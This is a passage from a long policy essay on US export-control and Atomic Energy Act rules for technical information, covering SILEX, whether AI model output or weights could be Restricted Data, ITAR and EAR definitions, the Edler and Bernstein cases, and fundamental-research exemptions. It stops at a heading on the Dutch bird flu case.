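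The Department published the first such notice on June 26, 2001. It concerned SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation), a method of enriching uranium. An Australian company, Silex Systems, had been developing it since 1992, and the American company USEC had bought rights to it in 1996. The notice in the Federal Register (2001) named the process and both companies and announced that the Secretary had classified "certain elements" of the process, but it did not identify those elements or explain why the Secretary thought they were dangerous.

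SILEX is a weak test of the government's power because the owners did not contest the decision, and an official told Secrecy News that the process had been "non-adversarial". The AEC had also already softened the doctrine for isotope separation. Under a policy dating from 1967, researchers could work openly on most new separation methods, and classification began only when a method showed "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities of special nuclear material. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes such information as classified at "adolescence" instead of at birth.

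The public notices may also understate how often the government has classified private work. Secrecy News once called SILEX a unique case but later corrected this. The head of the Department's Office of Classification recalled at least one other decision, on a different laser enrichment technology. His predecessor recalled that in the early 1970s the government had also considered some laser fusion work by KMS Fusion, a private company, to be classified. Neither man provided documents, but the AEC was looking for such work in 1972, when it issued a public notice instructing "any person" working on isotope separation to report a process once it had been demonstrated.

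Classifying details of SILEX may have kept them from competitors and foreign governments, but it did not settle whether anyone should build an enrichment plant that used the process. FAS and other arms control advocates objected that the technology could help weapons spread. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later licensed General Electric-Hitachi to build such a plant in North Carolina.

### Whether an AI model's output can be Restricted Data

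An AI model could produce nuclear information that nobody has reviewed, and there is little case law on whether that output would be secret. As of 2001, no court had tested whether the Act's control of private information is constitutional, according to Secrecy News. FAS's *New Declassification Reforms Are Classified* calls the policy "constitutionally questionable". The government has sued only one unwilling private party over Restricted Data, *The Progressive* magazine in 1979. The government won a preliminary injunction but dropped the case before an appeals court could rule.

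Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, argue that the Act may well cover AI output. The definition of Restricted Data does not depend on who produced the information, and the injunction against *The Progressive* covered an article that its author had put together from public sources. If a model gave instructions for building a nuclear bomb, they see a "high chance" that a court would find a violation. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if a company runs its own model, perhaps only the answers would be secret, because the company can filter them. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training), filtering becomes extremely difficult, and they suggest that the weights themselves might be secret from the moment they encoded the nuclear information.

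The Act's criminal penalties apply only to a speaker who intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe the information will be used to do so. AI companies have warned publicly that their models may soon pose chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Zhang and Henderson think the government could cite these warnings as evidence that a company had reason to believe its information would be used to injure the country. If a court agreed, companies would have an incentive to say less about what their models can do.

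"High chance" seems too strong. Zhang and Henderson acknowledge that the *Progressive* ruling does not bind other courts, and they do not discuss the written decision required for private information. This requirement would not help a company whose model reproduced information the Department had already classified, because that information is already Restricted Data. But if the model discovered something new, the company could argue that its output was not secret until the Secretary signed a decision. The government could answer that the Act covers "all data" and that a regulation cannot narrow it. A court would also have to decide who generated the output, since the rule refers to information generated by "persons", a term that includes companies but not machines.

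The written decision would be hard to apply to AI in any case. The Department designed it for rare events such as SILEX, whereas a widely used model answers questions constantly. The Secretary could not review each answer, so in practice the government would have to act against the model or its developer. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds in advance and give smaller developers a way to have their models evaluated. They expected the issue to grow as models approached the ability of undergraduate physics students, a level the best models have since passed.

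Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine a broader proposal, in which the government would classify dangerous AI research itself. They regard the Atomic Energy Act as an administrative precedent for such a system, but conclude that the system would be a classic prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication, which American courts rarely allow. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. If courts agreed, the government could restrict the release of a trained model more easily than the publication of a paper explaining how to build one.

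### The case for each default

The best argument for controlling a subject by default is that a list protects only against dangers somebody has already recognized. In 1940, American physicists led by Leo Szilard began holding back papers on nuclear fission. One paper reported how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* suggests that the German program might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result. A list of dangerous items drawn up in 1939 would be unlikely to include a property of ordinary carbon. A mistaken release is also much harder to correct than a mistaken delay, because officials cannot recall a paper that rivals have read.

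The same episode shows how to ease the burden of such a default. A committee of scientists reviewed the fission papers, circulated sensitive ones to a small number of researchers and promised eventual publication under the original date, so that authors kept the credit. Even so, *Physical Review* published a paper on the discovery of neptunium that contained a clue to the use of plutonium in weapons, and Britain protested through its embassy.

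One argument for leaving information free unless listed is that a definition broad enough to cover unexpected discoveries can also block useful work. The 1946 Act covered so much that industry could not develop nuclear power until Congress loosened it. Outsiders also have trouble knowing what a broad definition covers. FAS notes that some of the government's declassification guides are classified because they describe the exact boundaries of what is secret. A cautious researcher may therefore avoid the whole subject. The research lost to this caution is easy to underestimate because nobody can count projects that were never started.

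Restricting information can also slow the side that restricts it. Szilard, who had led the effort to withhold papers, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that wartime secrecy had gone too far. He said the rule that scientists could know only what their own tasks required had kept Americans from realizing in 1940 that they could produce enough uranium for bombs. Without the rule, he thought, the United States would most likely have had the weapon before the invasion of Europe. Szilard was a critic of the rule and could not prove this, but others reported smaller delays from the same cause.

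A controlled default works best where the subject is narrow, mistakes could be catastrophic and reviewers can answer quickly. The wartime physicists met those conditions fairly well because there were few of them and they knew one another. The conditions are harder to meet when thousands of private researchers work on a subject without contact with the government. The AEC's policy on isotope separation was a compromise for that situation. It left early research free and imposed control once a method showed practical promise. This avoided controlling the many ideas that would never work, but it relied on inventors to recognize when they had succeeded and to report it.

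## Wording the line between principles and controlled details

Whoever decides whether a document falls under a rule relies mainly on the rule's wording, and American rules use different phrases. The ITAR refers to information "required for" making or using a military item, the EAR to technology "peculiarly responsible" for controlled performance, and the nuclear rule to "details of the critical steps". These phrases sound alike, but applying them to the same document can lead to different decisions.

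### "Required for" and its exclusions

The ITAR's definition of technical data, in 22 CFR 120.33, covers information "required for" any of ten activities, from designing a defense article to modifying one. It also covers classified information and information under an invention secrecy order, whether or not it is required for those activities.

The section does not define "required". In ordinary English, something is required if the job can't be done without it. That meaning makes the definition too broad, because it would cover algebra, which nobody can design a missile without. It also makes the definition too narrow, because practical problems often have more than one solution, as Groves had pointed out. If engineers can make a part by either of two processes, neither is required, yet instructions for either would let a foreign factory make the part. For the definition to work, "required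 for" has to mean something like "needed by anyone who does it this way".

The exclusions keep basic knowledge such as algebra outside the controls. The main one covers "general scientific, mathematical, or engineering principles commonly taught in schools, colleges, and universities". Read literally, this sets three conditions: the information must be general, it must concern a principle, and it must be commonly taught. Newton's laws meet all three. A new theorem is general but not yet commonly taught. A table of one alloy's strength at different temperatures is not a principle, even if it is commonly taught.

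The section also excludes from the definition information in the public domain, "basic marketing information on function or purpose" and "general system descriptions". A manufacturer can tell a foreign visitor at a trade show that its radar tracks ships in bad weather and consists of an antenna, a receiver and a display, but it can't explain how to build the receiver.

The State Department tried other tests before it settled on "commonly taught". *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984), a memorandum from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, reproduces two earlier drafts. The 1980 draft exempted information that nobody intended, or could reasonably expect, to be applied directly to defense articles. The 1984 draft excluded general mathematical and engineering information "only and indirectly useful in the defense field" (a word seems to be missing).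 By April 1992, the department was excluding principles "commonly taught in academia".

Applying the earlier drafts required predicting how people would use the information. The main advantage of the curriculum test is that a reader can apply it with course catalogs and no knowledge of weapons. However, the number of colleges teaching something is only indirect evidence of how dangerous it is, which is the test's main weakness.

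The 1992 definition also included information that "advances the state of the art" of a listed article. Most good engineering research does this, so the clause could cover work simply because it was new. The clause was gone by the time COGR, an association of research universities, issued its handout *Summary of ITAR Regulations* (2001). By then, "required for" had also replaced "directly related to", apparently in a revision of July 1993. The State Department's summary of that revision in the Federal Register (1993) mentions software, assembly and reconstruction, but does not explain why the central words changed.

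### The portion that makes the difference

The EAR distinguishes "technology" from "required" technology, while the ITAR uses a single term. "Technology" is information "necessary for" developing, producing or using an item, and this broad definition mostly determines whether the Commerce Department has jurisdiction. Entries on the Commerce Control List generally apply only to "required" technology, which is a smaller part of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) defines this as only the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". The definition carries the label "General Technology Note", after the note that defines controlled technology for the whole list.

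The regulation explains the idea with an imaginary product X, which is on the control list if it operates at 400 megahertz or above. Technologies A, B and C let a manufacturer reach 399 megahertz, and adding D and E lets it reach 400. Only D and E are "required", even though the controlled product also depends on A, B and C. In the EAR, then, "required" technology is what separates the controlled product from an uncontrolled one. The definition excludes algebra because engineers need it just as much at 399 megahertz as at 400, so no one has to check whether schools teach it.

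The Bureau's other example is a switch for civil aircraft that a company modifies to work in a military aircraft. Information common to both switches stays under the less restrictive civil entry. Only the additional or different information falls under the military entry, so a single design file can contain both kinds of information.

The test is less precise when a list entry sets no numerical threshold. The entry for certain military aircraft specifies no speed or range, and the controlled characteristic is that the aircraft is "for military use". Under a note to the definition, any technology peculiar to making an aircraft military then counts as required technology, "regardless of significance".

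In 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a formal definition of "peculiarly responsible". Information would have qualified if anyone used it to develop, produce or use an item under the EAR, unless it met one of four exceptions. One exception covered information identical to that used in a lightly controlled product already in production. Two commenters supported the definition, with suggested changes. Twelve objected that it was confusing and would greatly expand the controls. The Bureau agreed and dropped the definition. Instead, it reworded the 400-megahertz example to identify D and E as the peculiarly responsible technologies. Exporters evidently found an example easier to follow than a definition with exceptions, but this one is easy partly because it has a specific number and five separable technologies, and engineers can't always separate their own methods so clearly.

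### What *Edler* added

A court placed a comparable limit on the ITAR. Edler Industries and Vernon Edler appealed their convictions for exporting, without a license, technical data about a tape-wrapping technique that manufacturers could use for missile components. The company faced a $25,000 fine. According to Circuit Judge Ely, Vernon Edler received a two-year sentence, suspended on condition that he serve ten weekends in custody.

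The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided the case in 1978. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996) describes its reasoning. The appeals court feared that a broad reading of "technical data" could seriously impede research and scientific exchange. It avoided striking the rules down by reading them to cover only data "significantly and directly related to specific articles on the Munitions List". When information had both peaceful and military uses, the exporter also had to know, or have reason to know, that it was intended for the prohibited use.

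"Significantly" excludes trivial details, which the EAR's note on military aircraft does not exclude. "Specific articles" excludes knowledge that is useful for weapons in general. "Directly" is harder to apply, and the Bureau of Industry and Security later illustrated it with a component on the Commerce list that goes into an aircraft on the Munitions List. Information required to make the component does not become ITAR technical data merely because the aircraft can't function without the component.

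The knowledge requirement concerns the exporter's conduct, not the content of the information. Relying on *Edler*, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the government could require a license from a firm helping a foreign enterprise develop a sensitive capability. The government could not normally require one from a university lecturer, or from an engineer discussing theory with foreign friends at home, merely because a listener might take the information abroad, where someone might use it to make arms. The same explanation of a technique could therefore need a license in a contract negotiation but not in a lecture.

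The State Department announced in 1984 that it interpreted its rule consistently with *Edler*. The Ninth Circuit reaffirmed *Edler* in *United States v. Posey* (Norris, 1989), upholding the convictions of a man who sold technical data on aircraft. But the words "significantly" and "specific articles" do not appear in section 120.33, so an engineer who reads only the regulation will not learn of these limits.

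### The nuclear presumptions

Part 1045's lists of subjects are a more detailed attempt to separate principles from specifics. The Code of Federal Regulations' *What are the classification and declassification presumptions?* lists six areas presumed to be Restricted Data and 14 presumed to be unclassified. Several entries form natural pairs, although the rule does not arrange them that way.

| Presumptively secret | Presumptively unclassified | What separates them |
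| --- | --- | --- |
| Details of critical steps or components in producing nuclear material | General descriptions of the production processes and their theory of operation | Level of detail |
| Material properties under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, if principally useful only for weapons work | Properties of uranium, plutonium and most of their alloys and compounds at standard temperature and pressure | Conditions and exclusive use |
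| Features of military reactors that civilian power reactors neither share nor require | Civilian power reactors and their fuel cycle, except enrichment technology | Exclusive use |
| The yields and deployments of specific weapons | Generic weapons effects, and the yield ranges of American tests | A particular object, and precision |

Level of detail is the most familiar of these tests. A description of what a process does and why it works is open, but the details of a critical step are controlled. The word "critical" excludes the many details in a plant's paperwork that have little to do with whether the process succeeds. To apply the test, a reviewer has to know which steps are hard.

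The conditions test depends on the physical conditions the information describes, not on its level of detail. A table of plutonium's properties at room temperature is presumptively open even if it runs to many decimal places, while a rough figure for the conditions inside an explosion may be secret, but only if it is principally useful only for weapons. The weapons requirement matters because scientists in other fields also study matter under extreme conditions.

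An exclusive-use test releases any information that civilians also need, which is a problem when the civilian and military versions of a technology are nearly the same. Civilian power stations use enriched uranium, so the test would release much of enrichment technology. The drafters exempted enrichment by name from the presumption of openness. The classified elements of SILEX, for example, belonged to a technology with a large civilian market.

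Finally, information can become sensitive because it concerns a particular object. The general effects of nuclear weapons are open, but the yield of a specific weapon is not. But naming an object does not always make information secret; for example, the mere presence of a material at a named Department of Energy site is presumptively unclassified.

The lists overlap. Experimental physics is presumptively unclassified as basic science, but it includes measuring a material under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, which is presumptively classified. The section doesn't specify which presumption prevails, though the narrower one presumably would. It defines "generally" as "as a rule, but not necessarily in every case", and says that someone arguing about new information should start from the presumption. Under the ITAR, by contrast, information that falls within an exclusion is not technical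 data, and no official has to weigh anything further.

(The section also contains a slip. It directs officials to the presumptions "in paragraph (b)(1)", which today contains only the entry on weapon designs. The explanation that follows refers to open areas as well as secret ones, so the drafters must have meant both lists.)

### Cooling a turbine blade

A harmless example shows how these tests differ. Jet engine turbine blades sit in gas that can be hotter than the metal's melting point, so engineers cool them with air. Suppose a company makes one engine for airliners and a hotter-running one for a fighter, and the fighter engine is on the Munitions List. To apply the EAR's test to documents about these engines, suppose instead that the Commerce list controlled engines above a stated gas temperature, which only the fighter engine exceeds. The nuclear tests do not legally apply to jet engines,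 but the ideas behind them can be used here.

The company's office contains six documents:

- a textbook chapter on how moving air carries heat away from a surface;
- notes from an advanced seminar on blade cooling that two universities teach;
- a brochure stating that the fighter engine's blades are air-cooled;
- an in-house design manual that the engineers use for both engines;
- measurements of the blade alloy at temperatures that only the fighter engine reaches;
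- the manufacturing drawings for the fighter engine's blade.

The table shows whether each test would withhold each document. It leaves aside whether anyone has published them, since publication has its own rules.

| Document | ITAR text | *Edler* | EAR "required" | Level of detail | Conditions | Exclusive use | Particular object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Textbook chapter | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
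| Seminar notes | Unclear | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Brochure | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Shared design manual | Yes | Depends on the exporter's knowledge | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| High-temperature measurements | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for now | No |
| Manufacturing drawings | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The tests give the same result only for the textbook chapter. The fighter's designers need the chapter, so the phrase "required for" would cover it, but the exclusion for commonly taught principles exempts it. Under the ITAR, whether the seminar notes are controlled depends on whether two universities are enough to make a subject "commonly" taught. Under the other tests, the notes are not controlled, because they are general and describe no particular engine.

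The design manual causes the most disagreement. It is detailed, no college teaches it, and the engineers who designed the fighter engine needed it, so it is probably technical data under the ITAR's wording. The EAR's test releases it, like technologies A, B and C, because it is also used to make an engine below the threshold. Under *Edler*, the manual may not relate directly enough to a specific listed article. Even if it does, the exporter's knowledge matters because the manual has a peaceful use, so sending it to a foreign airliner manufacturer could be lawful when sending it to a fighter manufacturer would not be.

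The measurements are a problem for any test based on a particular object. They contain no reference to the fighter engine and could pass for ordinary materials science, so it is also unclear whether *Edler*'s "specific articles" covers them. But they may be exactly what a rival needs to run an engine hotter. The conditions test and the EAR's test both cover them. The exclusive-use test covers them only until someone designs an airliner engine that runs as hot, when they become ordinary engineering data under that test. The EAR's test still covers them until officials raise the threshold.

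Even the drawings are not all treated the same way. Like the modified aircraft switch, the fighter blade may share features with its civil counterpart, such as the shape of the root that holds it in place. Under the EAR those features are not "required" technology, and an exporter could in principle send them separately. The conditions test does not cover any of the drawings, because their dimensions are not measurements made under extreme conditions.

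The EAR's test and the exclusive-use test come closest to the result most engineers would probably want, since they allow the release of the shared manual but restrict the measurements and at least part of the drawings. But both tests require the reviewer to know what the uncontrolled engine needs as well as what the controlled one needs, and often it is the company whose documents are under review that has this knowledge. A reviewer without it can still go by the level of detail or the name of a fighter engine, but would then withhold the manual or the brochure unnecessarily.

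### The moving curriculum

The scope of the ITAR's main exclusion changes with what colleges commonly teach, even if nobody amends it. For example, governments once dominated cryptography, the mathematics of codes, almost completely. By 1996, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it had spread through industry over some 20 years and become a dynamic academic discipline. The exclusion could therefore cover a lecture in the 1990s that it would not have covered in the 1960s, although the mathematics and its military use were the same.

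The rule is also somewhat circular. The first professor to teach a principle cannot rely on the exclusion, because the principle is not yet commonly taught. If all professors waited for a license before teaching it to classes with foreign students, it might never become common. The exemptions for research and published information prevent this in most cases, because they protect new science before it is commonly taught.

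There is a case for letting the line move as teaching changes. If hundreds of colleges teach a principle, a rival can learn it at any of them, so controlling it delays nobody. On this view, "commonly taught" is a rough test of whether a rival could rediscover the principle, and it stays current as curricula change. But the section does not specify how many colleges are enough, or whether a graduate seminar counts as much as an introductory course.

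The EAR exempts information that colleges release in catalog courses, without requiring that it be general or commonly taught. In 2015 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed adding both conditions from the ITAR to make the two sets of rules match, and said it intended no change in scope. Twenty-seven commenters replied that "general" and "commonly" could bring advanced or novel courses under control. The Bureau agreed and restored the old text.

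It rejected two more of the ITAR's expressions in the same rulemaking. It removed "general" from an exclusion for system descriptions because the word could be ambiguous and subjective. It also declined to exclude information on an item's "basic function or purpose" because other provisions already covered the point and the phrase was "too vague". The ITAR still contains all these expressions.

For system descriptions, the Bureau chose the word "non-proprietary" instead. Five commenters objected that some proprietary descriptions should also be free of controls. The Bureau answered that whether a company would readily share information with its competitors is "a fairly reliable test" of whether the EAR applies. An exporter can answer that question more easily than one about what is "general", but the test measures commercial value, not danger. A company may guard a cheaper way of making a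 harmless part while talking freely about an old weapon that no longer earns it money.

### Vagueness in court

In June 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether the ITAR required him to get a license for an encryption method called Snuffle. He submitted an academic paper and two computer programs, and later added two explanations in English, one on how to use Snuffle and one on how to program a computer to use it. In October 1993 the Department told him that all five items were defense articles, a legal category that also includes missiles.

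In June 1995, after Bernstein had sued, the Department changed its answer. It still treated the two programs as defense articles, but it now called the two explanations technical data and said the paper did "not appear" to be technical data. The Department confirmed in July 1996 that the paper was outside the ITAR. The final answer makes sense as a line between principles and instructions, because the paper described the method and the explanations told people how to operate it. But officials had taken four years to reach it, and they blamed the confusing way Bernstein had presented his request.

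Bernstein's lawyer, Cindy Cohn, argued that the rules covered algorithms and design structures, the building blocks of mathematics and computer science. The government replied that the exemptions for general principles and research had made the rules less restrictive for science since *Edler*. It pointed to many articles on cryptographic theory that scholars had published without a license.

In December 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled term by term on whether the wording gave a person of ordinary intelligence a reasonable opportunity to know what it prohibited. She upheld "technical data" after removing a circular reference from the definition of "defense article". She also upheld most of the public-domain exclusion, because its list of places such as bookstores and libraries gave readers concrete examples. But she held the exclusion for commonly taught principles and the exemption for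 fundamental research void for vagueness. In applied science, she wrote, what universities commonly teach may well overlap with what the government might choose to regulate. She added that journals often published cryptographic algorithms, which the Munitions List also covered, so a scientist could not tell which rule applied without asking the government first.

Voiding the exclusion would, on its own, have hurt the people who rely on it, because more information would then count as technical data. Bernstein benefited because Patel also struck down the licensing of cryptographic software as a prior restraint and held the technical-data rule unenforceable for cryptography. She doubted that the rest of the rule was constitutional but considered herself bound by *Edler*. As a trial judge, she could not bind other courts, and the Code of Federal Regulations still contains the exclusion she found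 too vague, in the same words apart from a few commas.

The government usually answers complaints about vagueness by saying that anyone in doubt can ask for a ruling. The 1980 draft of the ITAR offered advisory opinions for this purpose. Asking can take a long time, as Bernstein's four years show, and a cautious scientist might give up on the subject sooner than he did. Vague terms can also hurt the government when it prosecutes. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *DDTCs Failure to Disclose Publicly That Particular Riflescope Was Manufactured to Military* describes an arms-export conviction that failed because the State Department had not disclosed that it considered a particular riflescope "manufactured to military specifications", and the public had no other way to find out.

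## Exempting research by its openness or purpose

A rule that separates principles from details works only if somebody reads the document and understands it, which took officials four years in Bernstein's case. Most university research in the United States avoids this problem because it is exempt if the researchers are free to publish their results, so export officials normally have no reason to ask what the results are. The European Union and many other governments instead exempt research based on its purpose.

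### The Corson report

In the early 1980s, senior officials in the Reagan administration believed that American science was helping the Soviet Union build better weapons. They called for tighter controls on technology transfer, including scientific papers and meetings. After talks with the Defense Department in March 1982, the National Academy of Sciences and its sister academies set up a 19-member panel led by Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University. The panel's report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (National Academies, 1982), became known as the Corson report.

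The panel had better access to secret evidence than most academic committees. Its members included a former director of the National Security Agency and William Perry, a former under secretary of defense. Members without security clearances received them, according to the report's preface. Intelligence officials gave three secret briefings to the whole panel and two more to six members with the highest clearances. The panel also commissioned the Rand Corporation to study technology transfer and collected the views of university researchers and executives at high-technology companies.

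The panel concluded that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of American technology and that a significant part of this damaged national security. But nobody showed it a documented case of a critical loss that resulted directly from open scientific communication. The Soviets had gained more by buying equipment legally, spying, trading illegally and obtaining goods through other countries. The panel did not take the lack of examples as proof that campuses were safe, because Soviet efforts to collect information there were growing.

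The panel worried more about know-how than about papers. Know-how meant the practical steps, or "recipe", that turn a scientific idea into a product. The panel thought people rarely learn a recipe from a written account or a short conversation, and usually have to work alongside someone who already knows it. It therefore saw the danger in visitors who spent a long time inside a research project, not in those who read its papers or glanced at its equipment.

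The panel recommended no restrictions on any university research, basic or applied, unless it involved a technology that met all four of these criteria:

- the technology is advancing quickly, and new science soon finds a use in it;
- it has identifiable direct military applications, or it is dual-use and involves production techniques;
- its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term;
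- the United States is the only source of information about it, or any other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

The panel gave two examples of fields that did not meet its criteria and should therefore be free of restrictions. Research on monoclonal antibodies was moving quickly but offered no apparent military advantage. Aerodynamic design was plainly useful to air forces, but the science was mature and changed slowly. The panel said the government should consider classifying government-supported research that met the criteria and would demonstrably lead to military products in a short time.

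That left a small "gray area" of research that met all four criteria but did not warrant classification. The panel's main example was microelectronics, where work on campus could merge into manufacturing methods. For these cases, it recommended written agreements with limited terms. The government could bar citizens of designated countries from joining a project, but not from entering the building or enrolling in courses. It could also ask to see manuscripts when the authors sent them to a publisher, and would have 60 days to request changes. The university would keep the right to publish. The panel advised against using the ITAR or the EAR for gray-area research that the government funded, because an agreement would tell researchers about the restrictions before they began.

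The panel accepted that adversaries would learn from American publications, but thought the risk was tolerable because American industry and the military could turn new science into technology faster than the Soviets could. It called this strategy "security by accomplishment", nearly Ridenour's phrase from 1945. The strategy has the same limitation as Ridenour's, since a group content with an old weapon could learn from a mature, slowly changing field, and the criteria would leave all university research in such a field open.

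### NSDD-189 and its exception

President Reagan's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), known as NSDD-189, cited the Corson report and simplified its advice. The directive, issued on September 21, made it federal policy that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". It applies to research that the federal government funds at colleges, universities and laboratories. Its definition of fundamental research covers applied as well as basic research, so a professor's work to improve a product can qualify. The definition excludes proprietary research, industrial development and production, whose results organizations ordinarily keep to themselves.

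The directive makes classification the means of controlling research when national security requires control. An agency must decide whether to classify a project before awarding funding and periodically review its grants afterward. The directive does not mention the gray area or the written agreements that the panel had proposed for it. FAS notes that Harold Relyea, who wrote a book about these controls, thought the directive reflected the Corson report imperfectly.

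The directive forbids restrictions on unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". Universities welcomed it, but critics soon noticed this last clause. Because the export control laws are statutes, an agency could argue that it was still free to use them. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called the clause a loophole. It reported that a memorandum sent to Cabinet officers with the directive emphasized the agencies' power to control unclassified information under such laws, and did not mention the need for openness or for caution in using that power.

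Later administrations kept both the policy and the exception. Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, confirmed in a letter of November 1, 2001, that the directive was still in effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Sensitive But Unclassified” and Other Federal Security Controls*. Three months later, the Defense Department drafted a rule that would have required researchers to get its approval before discussing or publishing any findings from unclassified work it sponsored. The department withdrew the draft after academics objected.

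In May 2010 Ashton Carter, an under secretary of defense, sent the military services another reaffirmation of the policy. *DoD Affirms Policy on Open Research* (Aftergood, 2010) quotes his statement that when control is necessary, "classification is the only appropriate mechanism". Carter also told managers not to set up unclassified fundamental research in ways that would bring it under export controls. But his exception was broader than Reagan's. It allowed restrictions required by statutes and also those required by "regulations, or executive orders", which the executive branch can write without asking Congress.

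### How the EAR tests openness

NSDD-189 is an instruction to federal agencies, so a university has to check the regulations to find out whether it needs an export license. The EAR has the more detailed version of the exemption, in section 734.8, BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. Technology that comes out of fundamental research and is "intended to be published" is not subject to the EAR.

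Suppose a university group studies how to cool turbine blades, and a company that makes airliner engines pays for the work. The company lends the group a design manual containing technology that requires an export license for some countries. The group includes a student from one of those countries.

The exemption does not cover the manual. It applies to information that arises during the research or results from it, not to controlled information that someone releases to the researchers so they can do the work. Unless the manual has already been published, the group needs a license before showing it to the student, even if the group will publish all its findings in a journal.

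The exemption for the group's own results depends on whether the researchers are free to publish them without restriction. The rule defines "intended" by this freedom, so no one has to examine the researchers' plans. If the company could forbid publication of results that might help a competitor, the group would have accepted a restriction and the results would lose the exemption.

The company may still review drafts to check that the authors have not accidentally revealed proprietary information from its manual, and it may delay a paper temporarily to protect patent rights. Scientists at federal agencies or federally funded research centers can also go through their employer's review system without losing the exemption.

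Government funding can also come with restrictions. An agency might reserve the right to refuse permission to publish, or exclude foreign citizens from the project. The results then qualify for the exemption only when the researchers have satisfied all such controls and are free to publish. A general reminder of export laws in the contract does not count as a control, so a university does not lose its exemption by accepting this standard language.

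The status of a result can also change while the result stays the same. If the group decides to keep one set of measurements for a start-up company, those measurements become subject to the EAR. If it later drops the restriction, they can qualify for the exemption again. In neither case has anyone judged whether the measurements are dangerous. (As with other technology subject to the EAR, they might not need a license.)

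A university administrator can answer most of these questions by reading the contract, without knowing anything about turbine blades.

### The ITAR's version and the *Roth* case

The ITAR exempts fundamental research as part of its definition of the public domain. The wording follows NSDD-189, but the exemption is narrower than the EAR's. It covers only research at accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States, so a company laboratory that publishes everything cannot use it. University research loses the exemption if the researchers accept restrictions on publication, or if the government funds the work and applies specific controls on access and dissemination. The ITAR does not contain the EAR's list of acceptable prepublication reviews.

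The exemption for research is also part of the definition of public domain, which begins with information that "is published". But the exemption refers to results that researchers "ordinarily" publish, so a cautious university could wonder whether a result is exempt during the year or more that may pass between the experiment and the journal article. The EAR avoids this problem by exempting research separately from published information.

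An exemption for research results does not cover the equipment used in the research. After scientific satellites came under the ITAR in 1999, the Congressional Research Service reports, some researchers thought they needed a license to discuss basic research with foreign colleagues. Universities were unsure whether a project still qualified for the research exemption if it used hardware on the Munitions List. In 2002 the State Department clarified an exemption for certain space research with institutions in NATO, the European Union, the European Space Agency and major allies such as Japan. Researchers from other countries still needed a license.

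The best-known criminal case against a university researcher under these rules involved J. Reece Roth, an emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee. The Air Force had hired a small company, Atmospheric Glow Technologies, to control the flight of drones with plasma, an electrically charged gas, and the company gave part of the work to Roth's university laboratory. An American graduate student was supposed to handle the export-controlled data while a Chinese student worked on the rest, but the Chinese student saw controlled data too. In 2006 Roth also took project material to China, although the university's export control officer had warned him about it.

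Roth regarded the work as university research that the controls did not cover. A jury convicted him in 2008, and the judge sentenced him to four years in prison. In *United States v. Roth* (2011), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the convictions. It ruled that prosecutors had to prove Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data were on the Munitions List.

The case shows what the exemption clearly excludes more than where its limits are uncertain. The Air Force project came with restrictions, and a professor cannot remove a sponsor's restrictions by doing the work on campus or planning to publish it. The warning also made it hard for Roth to claim an innocent mistake. The government would have a harder case against a researcher who had received no warning and whose contract terms were ambiguous.

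### Courses in the catalog

Information is also not subject to the EAR if an academic institution releases it through instruction in a catalog course or an associated teaching laboratory. This exemption depends on where the teaching takes place, unlike the ITAR's exclusion for commonly taught principles, which depends on the subject.

Under the EAR, anyone can tell whether the advanced seminar on blade cooling is exempt by checking the course catalog, however many universities teach the subject. The exemption covers only classroom teaching, so the catalog listing doesn't exempt the same lecture if the professor gives it as a private consultant to a foreign manufacturer. Newton's laws, however, are outside the ITAR wherever the professor explains them.

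The catalog test relies on universities to choose their courses for educational reasons. The exemption does not limit how specific a course can be, so a university could in principle list one on a sensitive production method. A course aimed at a few foreign engineers would look suspicious, but an official who objected would have to argue about its content, and the exemption exists largely to avoid such arguments.

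### Exempting research by its purpose

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that agree on common export control lists, exempts "basic scientific research". It defines this as work done mainly to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles or observable facts, and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". The European Union uses the same definition.

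This test and the American one can produce opposite results. A university's applied research on a better battery can be fundamental research under the EAR if the team is free to publish, but the European exemption does not cover it because it has a practical aim. A company's secret study of why a material conducts electricity might be basic scientific research, but it fails the American test because the company doesn't intend to publish.

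The European definition resembles one in the Frascati Manual, the OECD's guide to collecting statistics on research spending. Charatsis argues in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process* that it is too general to help regulators. Scientists can describe the same project to colleagues as a search for knowledge and to funders as a route to a product. In interviews that Charatsis cites, one respondent thought that sequencing the human genome would count as basic research at a nonprofit university, although a private company was doing the same work. The manual notes that governments occasionally classify basic research for security reasons, so its definition does not imply that basic research is harmless.

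### The Dutch bird flu case

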